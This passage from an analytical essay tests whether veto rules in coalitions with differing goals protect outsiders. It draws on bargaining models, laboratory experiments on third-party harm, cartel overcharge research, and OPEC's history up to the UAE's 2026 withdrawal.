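Coalition members with different goals do not defer to one another, but vetoes can partly make up for this. If every *use* of the new power needs everyone's consent, a member who dislikes a use can refuse it and keep the status quo. Apart from what the coalition gives up to get the power, she has little to fear from its having more options, and she may well benefit.

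A simple model shows how much. Suppose two members rate the status quo and every option open to the coalition with independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With k options, the chance that at least one of them beats the status quo for both members is

1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k + 1)) / (k + 1).

If two members have unrelated goals, the chance that at least one option is better than the status quo for both of them is 25% with one option, 73% with ten and 95% with a hundred. Both therefore have good reason to want their coalition to be able to do more things. An outsider whose goals are unrelated to theirs has an even chance of preferring the status quo to whatever they choose, and cannot refuse their choice.

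A new option can still hurt a member indirectly. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to agree on a plan worth 5 to each of them when the coalition gains the ability to carry out another plan, worth 3 to Ana and 9 to Ben. Ben may insist on the new plan, and Ana may give in. She would then get 3, which is better than the status quo but worse than the 5 she would have had without the new option.

This case is still a problem for the moderation argument, because vetoes over how the coalition uses its power make it safer for each member to let it gain more. Members of a group that decides by majority have more reason to keep the group weak, since any of them could be outvoted.

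Members can divide some gains among themselves, and land and money are the usual examples. An acre or dollar held by one member isn't available to the others, so members can agree about the total and still quarrel over the shares, as oil exporters do over quotas and empires did over colonies. But if the total grows, there is a way to divide it that leaves every member better off than before, and they only have to find it and keep to it.

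An army, a fortress or control of the treasury can strengthen one member against its partners. Each member may want such power for itself but prefer that nobody has it if the alternative is another member having it. In that case, each member's desire for power works against the coalition's growth.

The same asset often fits all three categories. An army can protect every member at once, seize land for them to share, and attack any member that doesn't command it.

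### A conquest and its division

Suppose two members each hold 50 units of resources and can take another 50 from an outsider by acting together, raising their total to 150. If they can bind themselves to an equal split, each ends up with 75, so both vote for the conquest even if their final goals have nothing in common.

Suppose the conquest also changes the balance of power between the members. Perhaps the new territory includes a pass that overlooks the weaker member's land, and whoever garrisons it can dictate terms. If the stronger member can then take 80% of everything, it ends up with 120 and the weaker with 30. The weaker would rather keep its 50, so it vetoes the conquest.

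An agent that maximized the members' combined resources would go ahead in both cases, since 150 is more than 100. The veto protects the outsider here, but only because the members cannot trust each other, and the protection is fragile in several ways.

- The weaker member does not need an equal split. A third of the new total would leave it with the 50 it started with.
- It does not need certainty either. If it thinks the stronger will honour the equal split with probability q and otherwise take 80%, it expects 75q + 30(1 − q), which is above 50 whenever q is above 4/9, or about 44%.
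- The stronger can pay in advance. If it hands over 25 units that it cannot later take back, the weaker ends up with those 25 and a fifth of the remaining 125, which makes 50. The stronger still doubles its holdings to 100, so it can afford to add a little more and win the vote.
- A bigger prize can make up for a bad division. If the conquest raised the total to more than 250, even a 20% share would be worth more than 50.

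The advance payment works only if the weaker member can keep those 25 units safe from its partner, which may be hard if the partner is about to control the pass. The example may also overstate what the weaker member ends up with by treating its 30 units as final, since a partner who can take 80% this year might take the rest next year.

### When members believe a promise to share

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because wars destroy things both sides value, there should nearly always be a peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for why they fight anyway is that they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. A state that is growing stronger may offer generous terms today, but nobody can make it keep them once it is strong enough to demand more, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The same problem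 arises when the disputed thing, such as high ground, would make its owner stronger, because giving it up invites further demands.

Fearon was writing about adversaries, but his argument also applies to the two partners in the conquest, since nobody can enforce their bargain and the bargain changes which of them is stronger. The weaker member turns down a plan that could have made it richer because the plan would also make its partner strong enough to break its promise.

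The promise can be believable without an enforcer. If the stronger member would lose 45 or more by turning on its partner, breaking the equal split brings it at most 120 − 45 = 75, the same amount it gets by keeping the split. Partners whose economies or armies depend on each other may well be in this position.

The prospect of further gains can also lead the stronger member to keep its word. Breaking the split gains it 45 once, while each later conquest on the same terms would bring it 25. If its partner would never cooperate again after a betrayal, the stronger member has reason to honor the split as long as it expects about two more such conquests. So members can trust each other most when many outsiders remain to take from.

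That trust weakens as the targets run out. Before the last conquest, the stronger member has no future gains to lose by cheating, so if both members know it is the last, the weaker has reason to refuse to take part. Expecting that refusal, they may start to doubt the conquest before it as well. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt agents most reliably. But coalition members would also find a promise to share that power hardest to believe, since a member who ends up in control of nearly everything no longer needs partners. This might stop a coalition short of total domination, although by then it could have done outsiders a great deal of harm.

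*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models groups with no outside enforcer. Each person has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any subgroup with more than half of a coalition's total power can expel the others, and those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power. They can then expel one another by the same rule, so everyone has to consider what would follow an expulsion.

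In a coalition of three people with powers 3, 4 and 5, nobody has more than half of the total of 12. The members with 4 and 5 could expel the one with 3, but then the member with 5 would have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the member with 4. The member with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would face the same risk, so the three stay together.

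If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins, the first three hold 12 of the 22 total and know that their coalition would be stable without the newcomer, so they expel the newcomer, the most powerful member. In this model, having more power can get a member expelled, so it is not always rational for coalition members to want power for themselves, let alone for a partner.

The three-person coalition can safely gain power if the gain leaves the balance roughly as it was. Doubling everyone's power gives 6, 8 and 10, and giving each member 2 more gives 5, 6 and 7. In both cases nobody has more than half, and the fear of being next still holds the group together. If only the strongest member gains 3, however, the powers become 3, 4 and 8. That member then has more than half of the total of 15 and can expel the other two, so those two have a strong reason to block the plan beforehand.

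Members in this model have no formal vetoes. In a real coalition, a veto protects a member only while the others cannot or will not expel her. If they can expel her for voting no, she may vote for a conquest she expects to regret.

### What outsiders can do about it

Outsiders have no vote, but they can try to change a member's. Let r be the loss that the weaker member expects from their retaliation, and let b be what they offer it for a veto. If it cares about nothing else, it approves the conquest only when

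75q + 30(1 − q) − r ≥ 50 + b.

If it trusts its partner completely, q is 1 and the condition becomes r + b ≤ 25. If it puts the chance of an honest split at 80%, r + b can be at most 16.

Because any member can veto, outsiders need to threaten or pay only one, and they can choose whichever is easiest to sway. If an outsider stands to lose 50 and each of two members would gain 25, the outsider could offer the weaker member 26 and still save 24, even if that member fully trusts its partner. The stronger member could respond by giving up its own 25, which would raise the weaker's gain to 50. The outsider can outbid the stronger member if it would lose more than the two members together would gain, which is likely when conquest destroys part of what it takes. Mutual distrust also helps the outsider, because the weaker member discounts anything its partner promises for later, while the outsider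 can pay at once.

To do any of this, outsiders must learn of the plan in time, agree on who will contribute, and have something to offer or threaten. The people easiest for coalitions to exploit often lack all three. When they are the targets, r and b are close to zero, and the vote depends only on relations among the members. If the members can enforce the division, or the conquest barely changes their relative strength, q will be well above 4/9 and the members will approve the conquest under a unanimity rule.

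## Laboratory experiments in which a third party pays

How often a coalition harms outsiders depends partly on how many people would veto an agreement to protect a stranger. Experimenters can look for such people by letting two participants make an agreement that affects a third, who has no say.

### Vetoes on someone else's behalf

Werner Güth and Eric van Damme published an early game of this kind in 1998, based on the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, nobody gets anything. They added a third player who could receive money but had no say in the split. Their 216 participants, mostly economics students at Tilburg, played 540 rounds. When the responder could see the whole proposal, experienced proposers gave the responder about 40 points, roughly a third of the total,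 and the third player about 10.

Responders rarely rejected proposals. In the sessions where players rotated through several information conditions, responders who saw every share rejected 1 proposal out of 108. They rejected 18 out of 108 when they could see only the third player's share and had to guess their own. In that condition they turned down high shares for the third player as well as low ones, apparently because they treated the number as a clue to what the proposer had left for them. Experienced responders never rejected a proposal purely for the third player's sake.

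Proposers seem to have expected more of the responders. The third player's share fell close to the five-point minimum when the responder could see only her own share, and it was higher when she could also see the third player's. So the possibility of an objection gave the third player a little protection.

Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2007), in *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics*, describe the result as a tendency to neglect the third player fully, and suspect that the quarrel over shares took up the other two players' attention. I would add that a veto was also a poor way to help the third player.

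A rejection would have denied the third player 10 points too, so a responder who cared about that player had good reason to accept. The proposers were also dividing a windfall, and nobody lost anything they already had.

In *Social Preference in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, a 2002 study from Tilburg, the third player was a second responder. Half of the responders based their acceptance threshold only on their own payoff. The rest took the other responder's payoff into account, but not necessarily out of kindness, because responders were more willing to reject an offer when rejecting it did not worsen their standing relative to the other responder.

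*The role of morals in three-player ultimatum games* (Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia, 2019) studied a situation closer to that of a coalition that gains at outsiders' expense. Proposers could enlarge the sum to be divided by taking money from a charity that provides humanitarian aid in emergency areas. Responders rejected such deals, and more often as the harm to the charity grew, but only when they had full information about what the proposer had done. They were even more willing to reject a deal if doing so also compensated the charity. That condition most resembles an ordinary coalition vote, where a veto leaves the outsiders with what they had.

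In a second study, Casal and colleagues examined why responders rejected offers. The two most common motives were to compensate the charity and to narrow the gap between the responder's payoff and the proposer's. Few rejected because they thought the deal wrong in itself. Some vetoes were therefore objections to the members' shares, and a proposer could presumably have avoided those by offering the responder more. The moderation argument depends on objectors like the responders who wanted to compensate the charity.

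### Cooperation that harms a bystander

Members of a cartel have to keep their agreement as well as reach it. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) explains that, in theory, harm to outsiders could make collusion either harder or easier to sustain. It should make collusion harder if people care about how everyone fares. But theories of social ties suggest that two people may stick together more firmly when outsiders would gain from their falling out.

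*Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014) reports an experiment in which two insiders played a prisoner's dilemma once. Both earned more if both cooperated than if neither did, but each earned more by defecting, whatever the other chose. Cooperation also took money from a passive outsider, much as price-fixing takes money from customers. The experimenters varied the amount taken.

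Harm to the outsider significantly reduced cooperation. The effect remained after Engel and Zhurakhovska controlled for participants' stated expectations about whether the other insider would defect, and a fairly small harm was enough to produce it, according to Zhurakhovska's doctoral thesis, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (2014). In a working-paper version of the thesis chapter, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2012) attribute the result to guilt aversion, a wish to avoid feeling guilty.

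This is evidence against the objection, but an insider who defected in this game both spared the outsider and earned more than she would have by cooperating. A member who vetoes a plan like P2, the proposal to raise revenue from outsiders, instead gives up her own gain. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether members will keep a harmful bargain than of whether they will refuse to make one.

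Some people are also more averse to guilt than others. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) used a prisoner's dilemma in which a third party could lose money when both active players cooperated. Guilt-averse women in particular cooperated less often when the third party could lose money, whereas men and women behaved alike when nobody else could be harmed. The effect of a coalition on outsiders may therefore depend on who its members are, even if their financial interests are identical.

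In a coordination game, by contrast, a player who tries to spare a bystander can lose their own payoff. Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Coordination with third-party externalities*, studied pairs who had to make the same choice without talking. In the basic version, if both players chose the low option, they got 5 units each and a bystander got 4. If both chose the high option, they got 7 each and the bystander got an amount that the experimenters varied. If their choices differed, all three got nothing.

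Both the size and the direction of the effect on the bystander significantly affected players' choices. Players were more willing to give up money to avoid a large harm to the bystander than to avoid a small one or to bring about a large benefit. *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (2013), the earlier version of the paper, described the influence of the bystander's payoff as limited, because a large majority of participants took the action that raised their own income slightly even at the bystander's expense. The two descriptions are compatible, since an effect can be statistically clear even when most people still choose the money.

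The rules of this game made it hard to object alone. If one player chose the low option and her partner chose the high one, both lost all their earnings and the bystander was left with nothing. A player would therefore choose the low option only if she expected her partner to have the same scruple. A veto is easier to use because it doesn't require guessing about anyone else.

### Lying together

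Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, let pairs of players profit by lying. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number to player B, who then rolled in private and also reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player received that amount. An honest pair would match about one time in six. Player A could raise the possible payment by reporting a six regardless of the roll, and player B could guarantee the payment by repeating A's number.

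Pairs reported matches far more often than honest rolls would produce. Weisel and Shalvi conclude that collaboration encourages corruption because the norm of working together conflicts with the norm of honesty. Player B could usually have prevented a dishonest gain by reporting the true roll, but this would have cost both players money. Player A could not prevent one by being honest, since B could still repeat A's number.

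In these experiments, the money that participants gain by lying usually comes from the experimenter's budget. Participants may regard a research budget as nobody's money, so their lies are weak evidence of what they would do if a person bore the loss. In *Collaborative dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) examined this directly by combining results from 21 tasks, with 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. They found that joint dishonesty was higher when third parties suffered no negative consequences. Leib wrote in *Scientific American* that groups are more honest when they believe that their lies harm others.

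In the same analysis, groups lied more when the financial incentives were high. Experiments with small stakes may therefore understate dishonesty in coalitions outside the laboratory, which often have much more to gain. On the other hand, joint dishonesty was higher in laboratory studies than in field studies. Leib also describes it as contagious, so the second member of a pair can't be relied on to stop what the first has started.

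### When members can gain without doing harm

Most of these games tie the members' gain to the outsider's loss. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2007), in *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, separated the two. Members of two groups each received some money and could give any of it to either of two pools. Both pools helped the giver's own group, but one also harmed the rival group.

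Participants who gave anything gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool. Letting group members talk beforehand made them more generous to one another but no more aggressive towards the other group. This is strong evidence against the idea that groups harm outsiders for its own sake, and it suggests that a practical remedy is to make sure a coalition has a harmless way to get what it wants.

Halevy and colleagues' result weakens the objection less, because the objection doesn't depend on members wanting outsiders to suffer. The result suggests that Ana, Ben and Cleo would drop P2 for a harmless way to raise the same revenue, but they can't do that when their gain comes from the outsiders' loss.

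### Changing the decision rule

Ellman and Pezanis-Christou varied how two insiders reached a decision that could harm an outsider. The insiders ran an imaginary firm and always split its profit equally, so they had no reason to argue over shares. Production harmed the outsider unless the firm spent part of its profit to prevent the harm.

| Spent on prevention | Each insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
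| Nothing | €5.00 | −€6.00 |
| €3 | €3.50 | −€2.40 |
| €5 | €2.50 | €0 |
| €6 | €2.00 | +€1.20 |
| No production | €0 | €0 |

In "horizontal" firms the two insiders exchanged proposals until they agreed on one. In "vertical" firms a boss chose the plan and the subordinate could only accept it or quit. Either insider could stop production in both kinds of firm, so the experiment compares joint planning with planning by one person and does not test the effect of having a veto.

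When insiders could communicate freely, the horizontal firms were more likely than the vertical ones to harm the outsider. Without communication, the vertical firms treated the outsider no better than the horizontal ones. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou think that subordinates who could speak to the boss felt responsible for what the firm did. In the horizontal firms, the insiders' messages indicated a strong sense of "us" against the outsider. When insiders in these firms could exchange only proposals, the one who had suggested the kinder plan gave in faster than their partner, as if leaving the responsibility to the less scrupulous of the two.

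The published version, *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics* (2010), added a third type of firm, which carried out the average of the two insiders' proposals. These firms treated the outsider better than both the consensus firms and the firms with a boss did.

The payoffs suggest one reason. Suppose one insider wants to spend €6 on prevention and the other wants to spend nothing. Averaging gives €3, which cuts the outsider's loss from €6 to €2.40 without either insider having to persuade the other. Under consensus, the kinder insider has to win her partner over, give in, or hold out until there is no production and both lose everything. If she cares about her own money and the outsider's but not her partner's, she would prefer stopping production to causing the full harm only if she values each euro the outsider loses at 83 cents or more of her own. She needs to value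 it at only about 42 cents to prefer spending €5 on prevention to spending nothing. A member who is prepared to use a veto can protect outsiders with it, but a share in writing the plan can protect them at less expense to her.

This result counts somewhat against the moderation argument, though it comes from pairs with identical financial interests. None of these experiments compares majority rule with unanimity when a third party bears the cost, which would be the more natural test for a larger coalition.

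Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, used groups of eight, but gave each member the power to cause the harm rather than to veto it. Their 252 participants, mostly students in Bonn, chose between €10 and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. (Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus and that laboratories would have killed them all anyway.) Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, and if even one took the money, all the mice were killed. Here 58.6% took the money, significantly more than among those who decided alone (p = 0.04), and the mice died in every group.

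People excused themselves by reasoning that somebody else would take the money anyway. Participants who thought it less likely that the other seven would all refuse were more likely to take it. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation for children with cancer. When participants decided one after another, hardly anyone chose the donation after learning that someone earlier in the group had taken the money.

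Any one of the eight members could cause the mice to be killed by taking the money, so this result isn't evidence that groups with vetoes behave badly. Even if group members had been no greedier than people deciding alone, at least one of the eight would have taken the money in more than 99% of groups. If killing the mice had instead required all eight to agree, and each had agreed independently with probability 46%, the mice would have died in about 0.2% of groups. This comparison supports vetoes, although real members influence one another and a lone objector may come under pressure to give in.

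Falk and colleagues also estimate that 13.6% of their participants would refuse to kill however little difference their refusal made. This is slightly above the one in ten assumed in the earlier example of a single objector, but the bribe here was €10 and the participants had just watched a video of mice dying.

### Small stakes, strangers and assigned roles

Laboratory experiments involve small sums for both the participant and the third party. A participant who gives up €2.50 to spare a stranger a €6 loss shows some decency, but she might act differently if her pension or the stranger's livelihood were at stake. The finding that groups lie more when incentives are high suggests that experiments with small stakes overstate how scrupulous members would be in a coalition with more to gain.

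Most participants are also strangers who will not meet again. They have no favours to repay and little to fear from annoying a partner, so they risk less by objecting than a minister who has to keep working with the same colleagues. They may also feel less loyalty to one another. The outsider is equally anonymous, but participants usually know exactly how much that person will lose. Casal and colleagues found that responders needed this information before they would reject a deal. Members of real coalitions often learn about the damage late, or from someone with an interest in playing it down.

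Experimenters assign the roles in these games, so participants cannot choose partners who are willing to ignore the third party's loss. The share of objectors in a student sample is therefore a poor guide to their share in a coalition that recruits its own members.

The most serious gap in these experiments is that they cannot show how often people with different final goals come to share an instrumental one. Nearly all the participants earn money for themselves, and what they want it for plays no part in the design, so the experimenters have built the shared instrumental goal into the game. None of the experiments varies both the members' final goals and the veto rule. An experimenter could vary both by having members earn money for rival causes, letting the group take money from an outsider, and comparing decisions made by one person, by majority and by unanimity.

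Ellman and Pezanis-Christou mention suggestive evidence from outside the laboratory. German firms legally required to involve workers in management polluted less than comparable firms without that requirement. Workers may care more than shareholders about the air near the plant, in which case a wider membership helped the neighbours by bringing in people who shared their interest. But the law both gave workers a say and changed whose goals counted, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

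## Cartels: agreement on price, conflict over shares

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition among themselves so that their customers, the outsiders, pay more. Cartels avoid two weaknesses of the laboratory experiments, because their members choose one another and often have millions at stake.

### How a cartel works

Suppose three firms sell the same product. When they compete, the price is $8, which covers their costs and a normal profit. Each firm sells 40 units a month, for a total of 120, and total sales fall by 30 units for every dollar the price rises.

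Now the firms agree to sell only 20 units each. With 60 units on sale, the price rises to $10, and each firm earns $2 × 20 = $40 more a month. (They could also fix the price at $10 and let sales fall to match.) The buyers lose $180 a month. They pay $120 more for the 60 units they still buy, and they lose $60 by going without another 60 units, which were worth on average $1 more to them than the old price. No firm has a reason to veto this plan, though the buyers lose 50% more than the firms gain.

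The agreement is hard to keep. A firm that secretly offers customers a price of $9.90 can sell 40 units instead of 20 and earn $76 instead of $40. The other two firms have the same temptation, and if all three give in, the price falls back towards $8. The main deterrent is the prospect of losing $40 a month once their partners find out. If its partners noticed after one month, a firm would gain $36 and then lose more than that in the first month of renewed competition. If it could hide its discounts for a year, it would gain $432, or nearly eleven months of cartel profit.

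In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts of this kind make cartels fundamentally unstable. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the empirical research, describes how later theorists reversed his argument. Firms often can't tell whether their sales have dropped because a partner is cheating or because demand is weak. If they answer any sharp drop with a price war, fear of one can deter cheating, and occasional price wars would then be part of how the cartel works.

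In practice, cartels seem to find price wars too expensive. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that a price war is rarely a sign of success, and that members of the more durable cartels concentrate on monitoring one another. Members of a citric acid cartel in the early 1990s shared their monthly sales figures, and a firm that exceeded its quota had to buy the following year from one that had fallen short. Other cartels sell everything through a joint agency, so members cannot offer discounts. *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of cartel duration, concludes that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". It found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, while those with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to.

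In theory a cartel also becomes harder to hold together as it grows. Each member's share of the profit shrinks, but a member able to serve the whole market could still briefly capture nearly all the profit by undercutting the rest. This helps buyers, but for a different reason than the moderation argument gives. The extra members all approve of the high price but are harder to police. Even so, Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in industries with numerous firms, nearly always with a trade association to organize them.

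### How much buyers lose

Economists measure the harm by the *overcharge*, the percentage by which a cartel's price exceeds the price buyers would otherwise have paid. In the example it is 25%, which is also the median in the largest collection of estimates, compiled by the economist John Connor. The consultancy Compass Lexecon's *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* gives this median from Connor's 2024 edition, which covers 709 price-fixing cartels.

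Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the cartel, so each of these figures is an estimate. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, re-examined an earlier version of Connor's data with 1,119 cartel episodes. The median overcharge estimate was 23%, but a few very large estimates, the highest 1,800%, raised the mean to 45.5%. Some estimates came from comparing prices during the cartel with prices at another time and attributing the whole difference to the cartel. In about a third of the episodes there was no formal proof or admission of guilt.

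Boyer and Kotchoni used regressions to separate the effects of a cartel's characteristics, such as how long it lasted, where it operated and whether it rigged bids, from the effects of how its overcharge was estimated and published, such as the method of calculation and the type of publication. After correcting for the second set of effects, they found a mean overcharge of 15.5% and a median of 16.0%. They derived the correction from estimates of up to 49%, which they judged the most reliable range, and then applied it to the whole sample. If many of the very large overcharges were real, the correction is too strong.

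Even 16% is a lot of money when it applies to every sale for years. The figure also leaves out the loss to customers who stop buying, which is a third of the buyers' total loss in the example. American sentencing guidelines presume an overcharge of 10% and add another 10% as a rough allowance for this loss.

The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years in the samples that Levenstein and Suslow compared, but many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel ran for about a century before its first breakdown. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate in raising prices. A single objector was enough to end the cartel, as the moderation argument would predict, though that producer may have had commercial reasons rather than moral ones.

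These samples contain mostly cartels that prosecutors caught or that operated legally and left records. Levenstein and Suslow point out that nobody knows whether the cartels that escaped notice were similar. The bias could go either way, because attempts that failed within weeks leave few traces, which makes cartels look more durable than they are, while the cartels that no authority discovered may be the best run. A bigger problem here is that nobody has counted the sellers who had a chance to collude and declined, so the data can show how much cartels cost buyers but not how often a potential member's objections prevent one from forming.

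### Why cartels end

An agreement to sell 60 units doesn't settle who gets to sell them. Each unit of quota is worth $2 a month, and one firm's extra unit must come from another's share. The firm with the newest factory and the firm with the most employees may each think they deserve more. The firms can settle the dispute by letting everyone sell more, or one of them can leave.

| What the firms do | Units sold | Price | Firms' total gain | Buyers' loss |
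|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 120 | $8.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell 20 each | 60 | $10.00 | $120.00 | $180.00 |
| Sell 25 each | 75 | $9.50 | $112.50 | $146.25 |
| One leaves and sells 40, the others still sell 20 each | 80 | $9.33 | $106.67 | $133.33 |

Raising everyone's quota to 25 costs the firms a combined $7.50 and saves the buyers $33.75. If one firm leaves instead, it earns $53.33 a month rather than $40, its former partners' earnings fall to $26.67 each, and the buyers recover about a quarter of what the cartel was costing them. The buyers gain in both cases, although none of the firms is trying to help them.

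Levenstein and Suslow's evidence suggests that disputes of this kind break up more cartels than secret cheating does. They reviewed case studies of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. Cheating ended fewer than one episode in ten, while about a quarter ended because the members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. The most common cause, in just over a third of cases, was that the high price attracted new sellers. In four other samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together account for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but the figures don't separate the two.

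Most of these cartels test only part of the objection, since private firms all want roughly the same thing, profit. Levenstein and Suslow left OPEC out of their survey because governments running a cartel have more complicated aims, such as economic stability at home and influence abroad. Those aims make OPEC worth studying for anyone interested in coalitions whose members have different final goals.

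### OPEC's rules and its wartime members

OPEC is one of the few cartels with a written unanimity rule. The rule is in Article 11 of its statute, which also gives members a second chance to object. A resolution normally takes effect 30 days after the meeting unless a member notifies the secretariat of an objection before then.

The statute also makes it harder for outsiders to block a decision by making a separate deal with one member. Under Article 4, if oil companies retaliate against a member because of an OPEC decision, no other member may accept better terms that the companies offer in order to undermine the decision.

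Under Article 7, a new full member must have "fundamentally similar interests" and the approval of three quarters of the existing full members, including all five founders. Iran and Iraq are both founders, so throughout their war, from 1980 to 1988, each could veto any country that the other wanted to admit. The statute has a procedure for leaving but none for expulsion, so neither country could expel the other. A country that left would have given up its veto over decisions that affected its main source of income.

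Iran and Iraq both stayed in OPEC, voted together at Bali and spent much of the rest of their war arguing about quotas, which OPEC introduced in 1982. It's hard to think of two members with more sharply opposed goals, yet that opposition did little to protect oil buyers. In the quota dispute, however, they both wanted the same thing, a larger quota.

OPEC's members would deny that they are simply taking money from buyers. Article 2 of the statute commits them to stabilizing prices and eliminating "harmful and unnecessary fluctuations". It also requires due regard for a steady income for producers, supply for consumers, and a fair return for investors. In *What drives OPEC production policy?*, Roeben describes OPEC as a way for sovereign states to manage a resource that belongs to them under international law. Its founders also meant it to correct colonial practices that had kept developing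 countries from profiting from their own oil. The companies that dominated the trade before then had also colluded, as their Red Line Agreement of 1928 shows.

A price rise can impose a cost on outsiders without wronging them. If the earlier price was low because foreign companies had more power than the exporting countries, some of the exporters' gain is money they should have had before. But a high oil price also hurts poor importing countries that never had a colony.

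### Does OPEC hold back much oil?

In 2014 the political scientist Jeff Colgan published four tests of whether OPEC behaves like a cartel and found no good evidence that it does.

- Countries that joined OPEC increased their output about as quickly in the five years after joining as in the five years before.
- From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed 96% of the time.
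- Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in the main producers' output.
- Members used up their reserves more slowly than other oil producers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan allowed for reserves per person, investment risk and several other factors.

Michael Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, thought this went much too far. Countries may join OPEC just when their output is about to rise sharply, so steady growth after joining could conceal some restraint. Members may also set low quotas because they expect cheating. On the fourth test, which he found the most interesting, Levi suggested that a government that has decided to hold back its oil has less reason to offer investors good conditions, so controlling for investment risk would hide part of OPEC's effect. He also objected to treating an effect as absent because it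 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. By Colgan's estimate, members other than Saudi Arabia might be producing 6.6% less than expected, or 1.6 million barrels a day less in 2009, which Levi did not consider trivial.

In Levi and Colgan's *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan answered that this much oil was less than 2% of the world market, and that withholding it would raise the price by a few per cent at most in the long run. He added that the leaders of Nigeria, Ecuador, Venezuela and Iraq had repeatedly said they wanted to produce more, and that their budgets gave them strong reason to. Levi replied that this is weak evidence about the richer members at OPEC's core, and that an average over several decades can hide shorter periods of real restraint.

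Neither of them denies that Saudi Arabia may influence the price by itself. If it does, the harm to buyers would have little to do with OPEC's voting rule, because a country needs nobody's agreement to hold back its own oil. Saudi restraint also has limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the Saudis tired of sacrificing sales in the 1980s and more than doubled production in 1986. Prices fell sharply and stayed weak for the rest of the decade. Buyers probably gained more from this fight over market share than they could have from any clause about due regard.

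Later research by John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker, reported in Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect*, covered 13,248 oil fields, nearly every active field in the world, with data from 1970 to 2014. They concluded that OPEC had artificially shifted production towards more expensive oil. We would expect this if countries with cheap oil were holding it back, but Saudi restraint would explain the finding about as well as a joint effort.

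Roeben, who studied OPEC's production policy from 2019 to 2022, describes compliance with quotas as good, apart from a brief lapse in March 2020, but relied mainly on OPEC's own published statements. In *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, however, Atkinson (2026) recalls from his time at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, that its figures in 2019 showed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) producing well above its quota. The Emirati authorities disputed the figures, but the agency stood by them.

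OPEC's members seem to have agreed to restrain output far more often than they have restrained it. Colgan suggests that they still meet because a reputation for controlling the oil market brings prestige. In his data, OPEC membership was associated with diplomatic representation from about nine more countries. Prestige is a shared instrumental goal that costs motorists very little.

### The United Arab Emirates leaves

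On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced that it was leaving OPEC after 59 years, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 May. Under the 2012 edition of OPEC's statute, it would have remained a member until the following January.

The official explanation was not very informative. The Maritime Executive's *UAE Exits OPEC, Casting Shadow Over the Oil Cartel's Future* quotes energy minister Suhail Al Mazrouei as calling the decision "a policy-driven evolution aligned with long-term market fundamentals". Outside analysts have offered two main explanations, and both may be true.

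The first is unused capacity. According to American government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026), the UAE could produce about 4.2 million barrels a day in 2025 but produced only 3.4 million. Atkinson writes that it had spent heavily on new capacity and planned to reach 5 million by the end of the decade, which conflicted directly with OPEC's quotas. A row with Saudi Arabia in 2021 was so severe that ministers had to adjourn their meeting. In 2024 the other members tried to keep the UAE happy by raising its quota by 300,000 barrels a day. When the UAE left, Amena Bakr, an energy analyst based there, said the country wanted to use the capacity it had paid for.

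Atkinson's other explanation is political. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had fallen out over the conflicts in Sudan and Yemen, and were competing to become the region's main centre for finance and trade. The UAE had cooperated with Israel in retaliatory actions against Iran, another OPEC member, and it may have seen better prospects in closer ties with the United States.

Whether the UAE's exit supports the moderation argument depends on which explanation is right. If politics drove the UAE out, members' different goals weakened a coalition that was acting at outsiders' expense, which is the sort of protection the argument is about. If unused capacity drove it out, the members fell out because they wanted the same customers, not because their goals differed.

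The capacity explanation has better evidence, since the dispute went back years and the other members had already made a concession over it. The timing fits less well, because war with Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil leaves the region. The UAE therefore could not have sold all its extra oil straight away. Bakr answers that the UAE was thinking about the period after the war.

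The UAE's later output doesn't settle the matter. It reached 3.917 million barrels a day in September, 15% more than in February, according to OPEC figures cited by Reuters and repeated in EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026). That was 470,000 barrels a day above the quota the UAE would have had as a member. The IEA's estimate was higher, at 4.4 million. The state oil company disputed Reuters' account without saying which figures were wrong or supplying its own.

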